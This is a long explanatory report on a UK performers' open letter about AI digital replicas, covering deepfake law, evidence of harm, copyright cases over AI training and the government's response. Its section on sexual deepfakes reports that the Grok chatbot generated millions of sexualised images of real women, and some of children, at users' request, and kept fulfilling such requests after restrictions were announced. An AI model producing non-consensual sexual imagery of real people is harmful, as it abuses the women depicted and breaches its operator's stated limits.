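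The woman can also sue for misuse of private information. If she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, the court weighs it against the defendant's freedom of expression. The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing Elon Musk's company xAI for misuse of private information and under data protection law, because its chatbot Grok produced fake sexualised images of her. According to Moosavian's *How misuse of private information can protect the targets* (2026), hers is the first reported claim of its kind in the English courts.

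Moosavian argues that privacy law can cover a deepfake even though the events in it never happened, because courts already protect people from false private information. In *P v Quigley* (2008), a judge stopped the online publication of a novella that put a thinly disguised couple into invented sexual scenes. Judges generally treat pictures as more intrusive than text, so it would be strange for them to stop a written fantasy about real people but allow a convincing film of such a fantasy.

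This is a good argument, and free expression is unlikely to outweigh it, since courts have placed little value on publishing sexual images and have rejected tabloids' commercial excuses. But Moosavian herself thinks the test needs "modest adjustments". Judges developed it for newspapers that had obtained real secrets, and one factor they consider is how the publisher got the information, whereas an image generator invents it. A victim would probably win, but no court has yet decided Asato's claim or a similar one.

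A victim can sometimes sue without knowing who the wrongdoer is. In *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011), a court protected a woman whose intimate photographs were circulating online, even though she could not identify the people sharing them. A claim against an AI company or a platform avoids the problem of anonymity, which makes Asato's case important to other victims too. However, most people cannot afford a High Court action against a very large company.

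If the police do find the user, a court can take the fake image and the device that holds it. The 2026 Act contains a stronger power to order offenders to delete every copy they control, including copies on websites, but ministers had not brought that power into force by August 2026. It will not apply to offences committed before it starts.

### A fake video puts words in a politician's mouth

What a politician can do about a deepfake depends mostly on what it shows her saying. If it shows her boasting that she took a bribe, she can sue for defamation, provided the video reached other people and they can identify her. Since the Defamation Act 2013, she must also show serious harm to her reputation, which would not be difficult if the fake confession was widely shared.

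Now suppose the video instead shows her announcing that she is leaving her party for a rival. Her local members may be furious and her voters confused, but joining a lawful party is not disgraceful, so a court might well find that the video is not defamatory. A related claim, malicious falsehood, covers less insulting lies, but it requires proof of dishonesty and, as a rule, financial loss, which does not include losing votes.

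Labelling a picture as fake can also defeat a libel claim. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued over pictures in the News of the World that showed their faces on the bodies of people having sex. The accompanying article made clear that the images were fakes. The House of Lords rejected the claim because an ordinary reader of the whole article would not have believed that the actors had posed for the pictures. The same reasoning rightly protects obvious political parody, but it also means that defamation law doesn't help people who object only to the use of their face.

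Election law is faster but narrow. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds for believing it. A court needs only fairly slight proof that the statement is false to order the publisher not to repeat it. In 2010 an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas from his seat under the section for falsely claiming that an opponent had sought the support of violent extremists.

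The fake bribery confession would probably be covered if somebody published it to influence an election in which she was standing, because it concerns her personal conduct. The fake defection and an invented promise to cut pensions probably would not be covered, because they concern her politics. The pension promise could lose her more votes than either of the other fakes.

An article in LabourList (2025) proposed a broader offence of creating or distributing digital content that falsely claims to be a candidate, or to speak for one, with intent to deceive voters. It would exempt parody, satire and artistic expression. The offence would cover the fake defection because it depends on impersonation, whether or not the words are shameful. In PoliticsHome, an MP who had been the victim of a deepfake has called for legislation against AI identity theft more generally.

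The Online Safety Act makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, but only if the sender intends to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who only wants to change votes does not obviously intend that. The 48-hour rule applies only to intimate images. If the video breaks no criminal law, its removal depends largely on the platform's own terms. The politician could try a data protection claim, but she would first have to find someone to claim against, and would then face exemptions for journalism and art.

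LabourList quoted the MP George Freeman as fearing that a false video could be released 24 hours before a vote. Even a quick injunction could arrive after most people had seen the video. In practice, a politician's best response is to deny it publicly and immediately. This is easier for politicians than for almost anyone else because reporters will print what they say.

### How wrong is the sentence?

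The signatories are most clearly wrong about sexual deepfakes, which they give as a reason for urgency. They would have had a strong case if they had written that British law gives people no general protection against being copied. The government makes a similar point, saying that existing law does not give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice".

Film and television producers and technology companies that answered its consultation generally disagreed. They thought existing law was sufficient if properly enforced, and Pact warned against new legislation. They have a point about data protection, where people have rights but few can afford to use them. Their argument is much weaker for performers' rights, because even a well-funded regulator cannot treat a new synthetic performance as a copy of an old one, which is the gap Enser describes.

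The open letter's claim that there are no protections in place could do harm, even though some exaggeration is normal in campaigning. A woman who has read it may not report a sexual deepfake of herself, even though the platform has a duty to take it down within two days.

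## What evidence is there of the harms the letter names?

In the text on Megaphone UK, the signatories blame digital replicas for damage to performers' livelihoods, abusive sexual videos of women, and deepfakes of politicians "designed to harm our democracy". The strength of the evidence varies widely. Sexual deepfakes are by far the best documented, largely because in January 2026 one chatbot produced millions of sexualised images on a public website, where researchers could count them. The claim about livelihoods rests on a handful of disputes and on surveys of what performers expect. Fake videos of British politicians exist, but researchers who looked for an effect on votes found little.

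### Performers' livelihoods

An actor loses a fee when a company uses a synthetic voice instead of hiring her, whether the voice is a clone of hers or resembles nobody in particular. A personality right would help her only against the clone. Complaints about AI and acting often don't distinguish between the two cases, which makes it hard to tell how much of the damage the letter's proposal could prevent.

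The best-known British dispute concerns Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that the company Particle 6 launched in 2025. Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old performer, believes her face was used to create the character. In STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*, she describes having to sit down when she first saw it. Norwood's appearance changes from clip to clip, and Monroe sees the strongest likeness in a medieval-themed picture on the character's Instagram page. The actors' union Equity sought legal advice for her and said, in a statement carried by The Laconia Daily Sun, that she believed the character included her performance as well as her image.

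Particle 6 calls the resemblance a coincidence. Its spokesperson told STV News that nobody had used Monroe's likeness, image, voice or personal data, and that the company had developed Norwood "entirely from scratch".

A resemblance in one picture is weak evidence. A character whose face keeps changing will eventually look like some real person, and Norwood has had enough publicity for that person to find out. But Particle 6 may not be able to rule out Monroe's suspicion either. One picture on Tilly Norwood's website has "gpt-image-2" in its file name, apparently a reference to an OpenAI image generator. If the company relies on other firms' models, it can vouch for its own staff's work but can hardly vouch for every photograph those firms used in training. Equity's complaint about a lack of transparency is fair here, because outsiders have no way to check.

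Even if Monroe is right, her case is weak evidence of lost income. She has described shock at seeing the character and concern about her identity, rather than losing a job to Norwood. It is not clear that Norwood has taken many jobs from anyone. The website lists a music video and an "audition tape" as finished work, with a feature film and a short film still in development.

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, has a stronger complaint. In 2021 she made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that produces synthetic speech. She understood that the recordings would help make text accessible to people with poor sight. About two years later, a producer told her about "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice on a website that seemed to offer it for any kind of voice work. The BBC's *Stop using my voice* reports that the train operator ScotRail started using Iona for onboard announcements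 in 2025, replacing recordings of human announcers.

Unlike Particle 6, ReadSpeaker bases its defence on its contract with Potter, so the argument is about what she agreed to. The company told reporters that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to use synthesised voices for businesses and organisations. According to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*, Sky News had seen correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure her agents that it would never sell the recordings to anybody else. These statements can both be true, because a company can sell a synthetic voice while keeping the recordings behind it, but an agent reading that assurance would probably not have expected the synthetic voice to be used on trains.

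Potter got part of what she wanted without a court case when ScotRail decided to replace Iona. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, reported that the new voice was also synthetic and was based on an employee, Vannessa Sloan. ScotRail had used human recordings before Iona, and no voice-over artist has got that work back. A personality right might have given Potter a better claim against the use of Iona, depending on how a court read her contract, but it would not have stopped ScotRail from automating its announcements with the voice of somebody who agreed.

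The UK government's report on copyright and AI contains the clearest example of a replica doing work that a British performer is normally paid for. Someone used AI to recreate Stephen Fry's voice and narrate a documentary without his permission. Fry, a professional narrator, signed the letter. Whether he lost a fee is less certain, because a producer who clones a voice may never have intended to pay the performer.

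The largest numbers come from music. Warner Music Group and Sony Music told the government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services in recent years, and that takedown notices had worked only some of the time. One song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd had over nine million views and streams before it came down in 2023. Both companies have an interest in stronger protection, but their figure is believable given how cheap the technology is. Lost income is much harder to estimate from the number of uploads, because a clone with forty listeners costs the singer practically nothing, while one popular fake might cost a great deal.

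Surveys of performers mostly measure fear. In Equity's 2022 survey, 65% of performers thought AI threatened their job opportunities, as did 93% of voice actors, according to ArtsProfessional. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of the tools that performers now worry about. Its figures also don't separate the fear of losing work to invented voices from the fear of being cloned.

The same difficulty affects a more recent report, which Equity published in early 2026 with groups representing authors, musicians, illustrators and photographers. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* says the report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators and describes disappearing jobs and cancelled commissions. The report combines data from several organisations that campaign on the subject, and many of the people it covers don't use their face or voice in their work. Fleming, whose union contributed, complained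 in The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* that synthetic outputs compete with the people "whose work or likeness they are based on". An illustrator would be competing with imitations of her drawings, which a right over her likeness wouldn't cover.

Half of British novelists think AI is likely to replace their work entirely, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. AI can compete with novelists without replicating their likenesses. Since they are this worried anyway, worry among actors is poor evidence of harm from replicas in particular.

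On the day Equity publicised the famous names, it also announced a public poll in which 86% of respondents thought permission should be necessary before anyone digitally replicates a person's voice or appearance, according to The Stage's *Equity calls for legal protections against AI replicas as public support rises*. The poll measures what the public wants from the law and doesn't show how many people replicas have harmed.

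Some respondents to the government's consultation recognised the gap in the evidence. The industry body Creative UK proposed research into how replicas affect creators, and Mathilde Pavis, the legal scholar whose ideas Equity adopted in 2022, wanted officials to gather evidence on the "digital replica economy". The lack of figures doesn't show that losses are small, because actors aren't told when they lose a job to a cheaper clone. But without those figures, the signatories' statement about livelihoods is, for now, a reasonable expectation supported by some real cases.

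### Sexual deepfakes

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owns. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation.

With earlier tools, an abuser had to find a program, upload a photograph, generate a sexual fake in private and then publish it somewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok combined these steps in one public post. The woman in the picture, and anyone following the conversation, could see both the request and the result.

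Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated how many were sexual and also reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provides a third count. The Delft University study by Fontana and colleagues covers a later period, after X had introduced restrictions.

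| Who counted | Material examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
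| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images, 19 February–27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | About 3% |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Its estimate is lower than the CCDH's partly because it left out men and children. The CCDH also counted people in swimwear.

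None of the January figures is a count of victims. The CCDH did not examine users' requests, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from images of people Grok invented, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. The CCDH's definition of a sexualized image would also include the picture of Musk in a bikini.

Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The difference in scale is clear, although the comparison slightly understates the forum's output because videos take more effort to make than still pictures.

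The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 overall. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 18,000 to 28,000. Judging the age of a person in an AI-generated picture is a harder problem, and errors there could move the figure in either direction.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to create images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

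The Delft study is the best evidence of what happened next. The researchers repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies and collected about two million conversations. They ran those with images through an AI model, which flagged 2,643 where a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualised picture of a real person. A human annotator reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them, the share is 2.94%.

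The 65% and 3% figures for Grok's images don't show how far abuse fell, because the January counts included any sexualised picture, whereas the Delft researchers counted only explicit requests about real people. The restrictions probably reduced the number of images, but Grok was still carrying out such requests more than two months after X said it had stopped them. The study may also have missed some of the worst material, since the researchers could no longer retrieve images from 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of them because they were abusive.

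Women were the main targets. Fontana and colleagues used a model to classify the people in the pictures, and it labelled 80.9% of them as feminine-presenting. Human checks agreed with these labels almost every time. The model also classified 23.9% of targets as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but these figures are much less reliable, because its labels for public role were right in only 52% of the cases checked and the human annotators often disagreed with each other. It is still safe to say that the targets included both famous and unknown women, which supports the signatories' claim that the problem goes beyond performers.

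Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and banning them would have taken little effort.

In 42% of the confirmed cases, users asked Grok to remove clothing or show more of the body, and in 54% they asked for a more sexualised outfit. One conversation could include both requests. Some of these images, such as those of women in bikinis, may fall outside the English offences on intimate images, so a wider right could cover some documented abuse that those offences do not.

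For the effect on victims, the Delft researchers cite an earlier study by McGlynn and colleagues, who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a category that also includes real photographs. McGlynn's team found that the harm went beyond immediate distress to isolation and the breakdown of relationships.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site in Britain. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse. It set aside the question of protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age restrictions. Nine months after the episode, Ofcom was still gathering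 evidence and had not issued provisional findings.

All the Grok figures are global. In Britain, the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people for the office of the police chief scientific adviser, which published the results in November 2025. Seven per cent said that someone had depicted them in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and about half of those had told the police. Seven per cent of British adults would be more than three million people, which seems too high for a time before the Grok episode. The reporting rate is also suspiciously high for a sexual offence. Some respondents may have had a different kind of image in mind, but the survey would also have missed people who didn't know that a fake of them existed. The true figure is very uncertain, but even 1% would be over half a million adults.

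### Politicians

The false defection imagined in the previous section has happened to a real MP. In October 2025 a video circulated that appeared to show George Freeman, the Conservative member for Mid Norfolk, announcing that he had joined Reform UK. He had not, and he reported the video to the police. The case shows that anyone can now make a plausible fake of a fairly obscure politician. It is much weaker evidence of harm to democracy, since Freeman could deny the story at once and no election was under way.

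Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign for the July 2024 general election, and 11 more in that summer's European and French elections. They found no evidence that the material had meaningfully changed a result. They were more concerned about voters who could no longer tell what was real and about the abuse of candidates.

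Sixteen is far fewer than the millions of Grok images, though the researchers counted only items that went viral. The finding is also more than two years old. Generated video has improved greatly since then, and the study came before the Scottish and Welsh elections of May 2026. The study is good evidence against the claim that deepfakes had already damaged British elections by 2024, but only moderate evidence about the next general election.

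Experiments suggest why the effect on votes might be small. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. The video was more likely to leave viewers unsure whether it was real than to deceive them. Those who felt unsure then trusted news on social media less.

*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber et al., 2021) tested a fake video of a Dutch Christian Democrat on 278 people. Viewers thought less of the politician afterwards, but their opinion of his party hardly changed. Both experiments used one video and measured reactions soon afterwards, so they can't show what a stream of better fakes would do over a campaign. The Dutch result is still relevant to the letter, because damage to one person's reputation is the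 sort of harm that a personal right could address, whereas no individual could sue over a general decline in trust.

For some politicians the more immediate danger is sexual abuse. The Delft researchers found that politicians were among the people Grok's users targeted, and Jess Asato, the Labour MP suing xAI, objects to sexualised images rather than invented speeches. Her case is as relevant to the letter's warning about the abuse of women as to its warning about democracy.

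## Did AI companies take artists' work unlawfully?

The signatories accuse AI companies of "the industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models", carried out "with complete disregard for longstanding UK copyright laws". The explanatory note underneath the letter on Megaphone UK says that tech companies "have been helping themselves" to the creative workforce's intellectual property and personal data. Some headlines have credited that line to the letter, but the note is not part of the text that people signed.

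Hardly anybody disputes that AI companies used artists' work. The UK government accepts that developers widely use creators' work for training, and that the most advanced models need billions of items. Proving that this use was unlawful is much harder, mainly because of where the training happened.

### Where training copies a work

*AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, follows the academics Hayleigh Bosher and Andres Guadamuz in dividing the process into four stages. Suppose a company is training a video generator, and one of the billions of items in its training data is an episode of a British hospital drama.

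The company's software first finds the episode online and downloads it, or the company gets it in a dataset that somebody else put together. Either way, the company now has a copy of the whole programme. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who makes such a copy in Britain needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies.

The closest exception, section 29A, is for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. It permits copying only for non-commercial research, and only by people who have lawful access to the work. A university team studying how television dialogue has changed could rely on it, but a company building a product to sell could not. The section also forbids the university from passing its copies to the company without the copyright owner's consent.

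Still in the first stage, the company prepares the episode for training. It removes duplicates, cuts the video into standard clips and often compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers recording features such as shapes and textures. These steps create more copies. Guadamuz has argued that works become unrecognisable during this cleaning, which makes it harder to bring a claim over any one work. That may be true of text that a company has broken into fragments. It is less convincing when software can turn the numbers back into a picture, because a compressed version can still be a copy, as an MP3 of a song is.

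Another exception, section 28A, allows temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no independent economic significance. A company would struggle to describe a dataset that way if it keeps the files for months and uses them for one model after another.

The second stage is training, in which the company fits the model to this material. To train an image generator, developers commonly add random noise to a picture and make the model predict the noise. Software compares the prediction with the noise that was added and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After a great many adjustments, the model can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. The finished weights normally contain no playable copy of the episode, though models sometimes memorise particular items and reproduce them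 later. The computer must also briefly copy the clips while processing them, and no British court has decided whether those copies infringe.

In the third stage, called inference, the model processes a user's request for a video, and in the fourth it generates one. The output infringes copyright if it reproduces a substantial part of the episode. A new scene set in a similar hospital does not, because copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas, not the ideas themselves.

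A company that did all of this in Britain, for profit and without licences, would therefore very probably infringe copyright by collecting and storing the material, whether or not the finished model is lawful.

But most of the large models come from outside Britain. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place normally applies. Developers often choose countries with flexible rules. Japan and Singapore have exceptions that cover commercial data mining, the European Union allows it unless the owner has opted out, and American developers rely on a general defence of "fair use". An American company does not break British copyright law by copying a British drama on servers in Virginia.

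British start-ups more often fine-tune a model that a foreign company has already trained, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. If they do this in Britain, British law applies. This has the rather perverse result that a start-up in Leeds needs permission to use a few thousand clips, while British law doesn't apply to a foreign company that copied millions abroad.

Even where British law applies, an actor in the drama would rarely have a claim, because actors seldom own the copyright and have often signed their performers' rights over to the producer. The British Equity Collecting Society says in *The government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday* that screen performers typically do not control how others exploit the productions they appear in.

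### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images came closest to getting a British court to rule on AI training. In 2023 it sued the London company Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs without permission.

Getty alleged that Stability had copied its pictures during training, that Stable Diffusion's output reproduced some of them, and that Stability had infringed Getty's database rights. It also brought trade mark claims, because some generated pictures carried versions of Getty's watermark. Finally, it accused Stability of secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them.

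Getty's claims about training, output and the database were no longer before the court by the end of the trial in June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and the database claim fell with the others. So even a case against a British company did not produce a ruling on training under British law.

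That left secondary infringement as the main copyright issue. A business can be liable for importing, possessing or distributing an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy infringes. An article made abroad counts if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Parliament had in mind goods such as pirated records. Getty argued that the rule also covered the weights of Stable Diffusion, which people in Britain could download.

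In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted the first step in this argument, that an infringing copy could be something intangible, such as a computer file. But she called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived" and held that an infringing copy must contain or reproduce the work at some point, which the weights had never done. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her describing the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

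The ruling does not establish that training is lawful. The judge said that developing Stable Diffusion had involved reproducing copyright works by storing the images locally and in the cloud. She held only that this did not make the finished model a copy. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that she also thought Getty might be able to sue wherever the training had taken place. Getty has a second case against Stability in the United States.

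Stability won a formal dismissal of the abandoned claims in December, but the judge insisted that the order record that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions and then dropped them. She explained in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that nobody should later be able to suggest the court had decided them. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this "a remarkable outcome" for a case that was supposed to settle the matter.

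Getty did win part of its trade mark claim over the watermarks. This had little practical effect because Stability had already retired the model versions concerned. A watermark in a generated picture is a useful clue to what a model was trained on, but film actors' performances don't carry watermarks.

At the same hearing in December, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying that reasonable lawyers might differ on it. Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* in the week of the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

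If Getty wins, companies could face British claims over models trained abroad, but perhaps not over the best-known ones. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge distinguished downloading a model from using it on someone else's server, and held that using it that way is not importation. People generally use ChatGPT and Gemini on the companies' servers, so unless the Court of Appeal also changes that part of the ruling, a victory for Getty would mainly affect developers whose models people can download.

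### A settlement in California and a ruling in Munich

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It had downloaded millions of books from pirate collections known as "shadow libraries", and authors sued it in California. In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v Anthropic* held that training on the books was fair use, because its purpose was very different from reading, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

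The case is the strongest support in the dispute for the word "theft", since a company took books from pirate sites when it could have bought them. It also weakens the signatories' argument, because they object to training, and the same judge found nothing unlawful in the training. The case is a limited guide to actors' claims, because the authors had records of which books were in the pirate libraries, and no comparable case has shown in such detail whose screen performances a company used.

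A court in Munich took a different view of memorisation in November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the German exception for data mining did not cover them. It found OpenAI liable for damages but did not set an amount.

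The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. On the evidence before the London judge, the model did not store Getty's pictures, whereas the Munich judges could read the lyrics in the chatbot's output. Together, the rulings suggest that whether a model is a copy depends on what it has memorised. That would help a songwriter with a famous chorus more than an actor whose performance only slightly affected how a model draws faces.

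### The companies' defence

AI companies argue that a model learns from works in roughly the way people do. A drama student can watch every film Judi Dench has made, learn something about timing and use it on stage without owing Dench anything. According to Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?*, an expert report in the Getty case made a technical version of this argument, saying that image generators do not store their training data but learn "the statistics of patterns" associated with particular concepts.

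An early version of Stable Diffusion was too small to be a compressed archive of all the pictures Stability trained it on. The file was about four gigabytes, and there were roughly two billion pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, enough for two letters of the alphabet. But this is only an average, and the model could still have memorised a picture that appeared in the data hundreds of times.

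The argument is strong when it concerns the finished model but much weaker as a defence of the whole process, because the company has to copy the works onto its servers before the model can learn from them, which the drama student did not need to do.

American companies defend that copying as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. *Bartz* shows that a company can win this argument, but it doesn't settle the question for other companies. By March 2026, more than 70 copyright cases about AI had reportedly started in American courts. The market effect is probably the most dangerous factor for makers of image, music and video generators, since their products can compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

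The companies can also say that training has uses unrelated to entertainment. Breast cancer screening tools and apps that identify fungi are trained on images, and a rule requiring permission for every item would apply to them too. Licensing everything is probably impossible, because there are billions of items and their owners often can't be traced.

Some AI companies do buy licences, including for recordings from Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group. In June 2026 Getty itself signed a deal with OpenAI, which Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, calls a "display agreement". The name suggests that the deal covers showing Getty's pictures to users, so it may not be a licence for training. Licensing deals show that some companies are willing to pay, and they make it harder for the others to claim that paying was impossible.

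### What the creators say in reply

Equity's reply is about how the companies obtained the work. In *This isn't innovation, it's exploitation*, an article for the Morning Star, Fleming says artists should know how a company will use their work, be able to refuse, and be paid if they agree. A performer who was never asked has the same complaint whether or not a model stores copies.

Disclosure matters most of these demands in practice, because the other two are very difficult to enforce without it. Even Getty, a large company with its own lawyers, could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. Getty said after the judgment, in a statement published by BusinessCloud, that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single AI company, and it asked governments for stronger transparency rules. An individual actor could not realistically spend that much on a case.

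Licensing does not guarantee that performers are paid, because the owner of a film or recording can license it and keep the money. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports that the American Federation of Musicians is suing Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, in breach of a collective agreement. If that is true, the AI companies obtained licences, as creators had asked, but the performers still got nothing. Actors face the same risk from studios, so a law requiring licences would help them only if their contracts or the law also gave them a share of the money.

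In October 2026 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' federation and both branches of the Writers Guild asked a federal judge to reject OpenAI's fair use defence in a case brought by news publishers and writers. They argued that unlicensed training harms "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as the companies that own it, according to Phillips in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*.

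### Is it theft?

Copying a work without permission is not theft in English criminal law. Under the Theft Act 1968, theft means dishonestly taking someone else's property and intending to deprive them of it permanently. When a company copies a film, the owner still has the film and the copyright. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, intending to read it and return it, was not guilty of stealing the information in it. Lawyers call unlicensed copying infringement, and the owner usually has to sue over it. Copyright law also has criminal offences, mainly for people who trade in pirated goods.

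Equity's other statements make it fairly clear that it is using "theft" as a moral charge. The Canary reported that the union described the government's former opt-out plan as "legalising theft". If theft only meant breaking the law, an act would stop being theft once Parliament allowed it, so Equity evidently thinks that taking people's work without asking would be wrong whatever the statute said. That is a reasonable position and many people share it, but a court cannot enforce it.

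The signatories add a legal claim to their moral one when they say that the companies disregarded UK copyright laws. This implies a breach of British law that no British court has found. They could have defended a more careful claim, that companies copied artists' work on an enormous scale without permission, mostly in countries where British law did not apply.

### Equity's data access requests

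Copyright is of limited use to an actor who doesn't own the film, so Equity has also tried data protection law. A person can send an organisation a subject access request, which requires it to say whether it holds personal data about them and to provide a copy. The organisation normally has a month to answer and cannot usually charge a fee. *Generative AI fourth call for evidence*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, confirms that people's data rights apply to personal data in training sets and in a model's output.

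In October 2025 Fleming announced that Equity would coordinate large numbers of such requests to technology companies and producers. The union was then supporting Briony Monroe, the performer who suspected that the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood had her face. The plan was partly to get information and partly a bargaining tactic, since a company that has to answer thousands of individual requests may prefer to negotiate with a union.

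It is a clever idea, because an actor does not need to own anything or prove that a company copied her. But companies can reply that a dataset of several billion clips has no index of the people in it, and data protection law does not generally require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify someone. To find one actor's face, a company might have to run facial recognition on everyone else's, which would create another privacy problem.

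Equity does not appear to have published any reply in which an AI company admits to training on a member's performances. In its note under the letter, more than a year after the announcement, Equity still complains about a lack of transparency, which suggests that the requests had not revealed much.

A useful reply would not necessarily give the actor control either. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data under European data protection law, so Fleming overstates the rule in writing that companies cannot process such data without informed consent. AI developers usually rely on another ground, their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The law firm Cripps, responding to one of the regulator's consultations, argued that telling people how a developer will use their data gives them no more power over it. An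 actor who learned that her performances were in a dataset could object and ask the company to delete them, but removing their effect from an already trained model would be much harder.

### Training and replicas are separate problems

The signatories move from training to replicas in one sentence, writing that "these generative AI models" now pose a new threat. The two issues are connected because a model must be trained on a great deal of material before it can generate any convincing face. But a law that solved one could do almost nothing about the other.

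If Parliament gave everyone a personality right and changed nothing else, a company could still train a video generator on forty episodes of a hospital drama and use it to make a new series with doctors who resemble no real person. The original actors might lose work to the new series, but they would have no claim under the new right because the series contains no replica of them. The company would also owe them nothing for the training.

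Suppose instead that Parliament banned unlicensed training and the ban worked perfectly, even abroad. A studio that owned the hospital drama could still license it to the same company without asking the cast, unless their contracts gave them a say. People could also still make replicas of strangers. A user could upload a schoolteacher's photograph to a lawfully trained model and ask for a sexual video of her. The company would not need to have trained on pictures of her, because the user's photograph would be enough. Many of the people whose pictures Grok altered in January 2026 were in that position.

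## How has the government responded?

DCMS, Lisa Nandy's department, responded to the letter through the press on 30 November. Inquisitr reported that the department said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that a consultation on digital replicas would begin before the end of the year. It was unclear that day whether Nandy had written back to the signatories, and the consultation did not appear to have opened by 6 December. The Prime Minister also published a two-page letter about AI on the evening of 30 November, but he addressed it to the MPs who chair the Commons select committees, not to Equity (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

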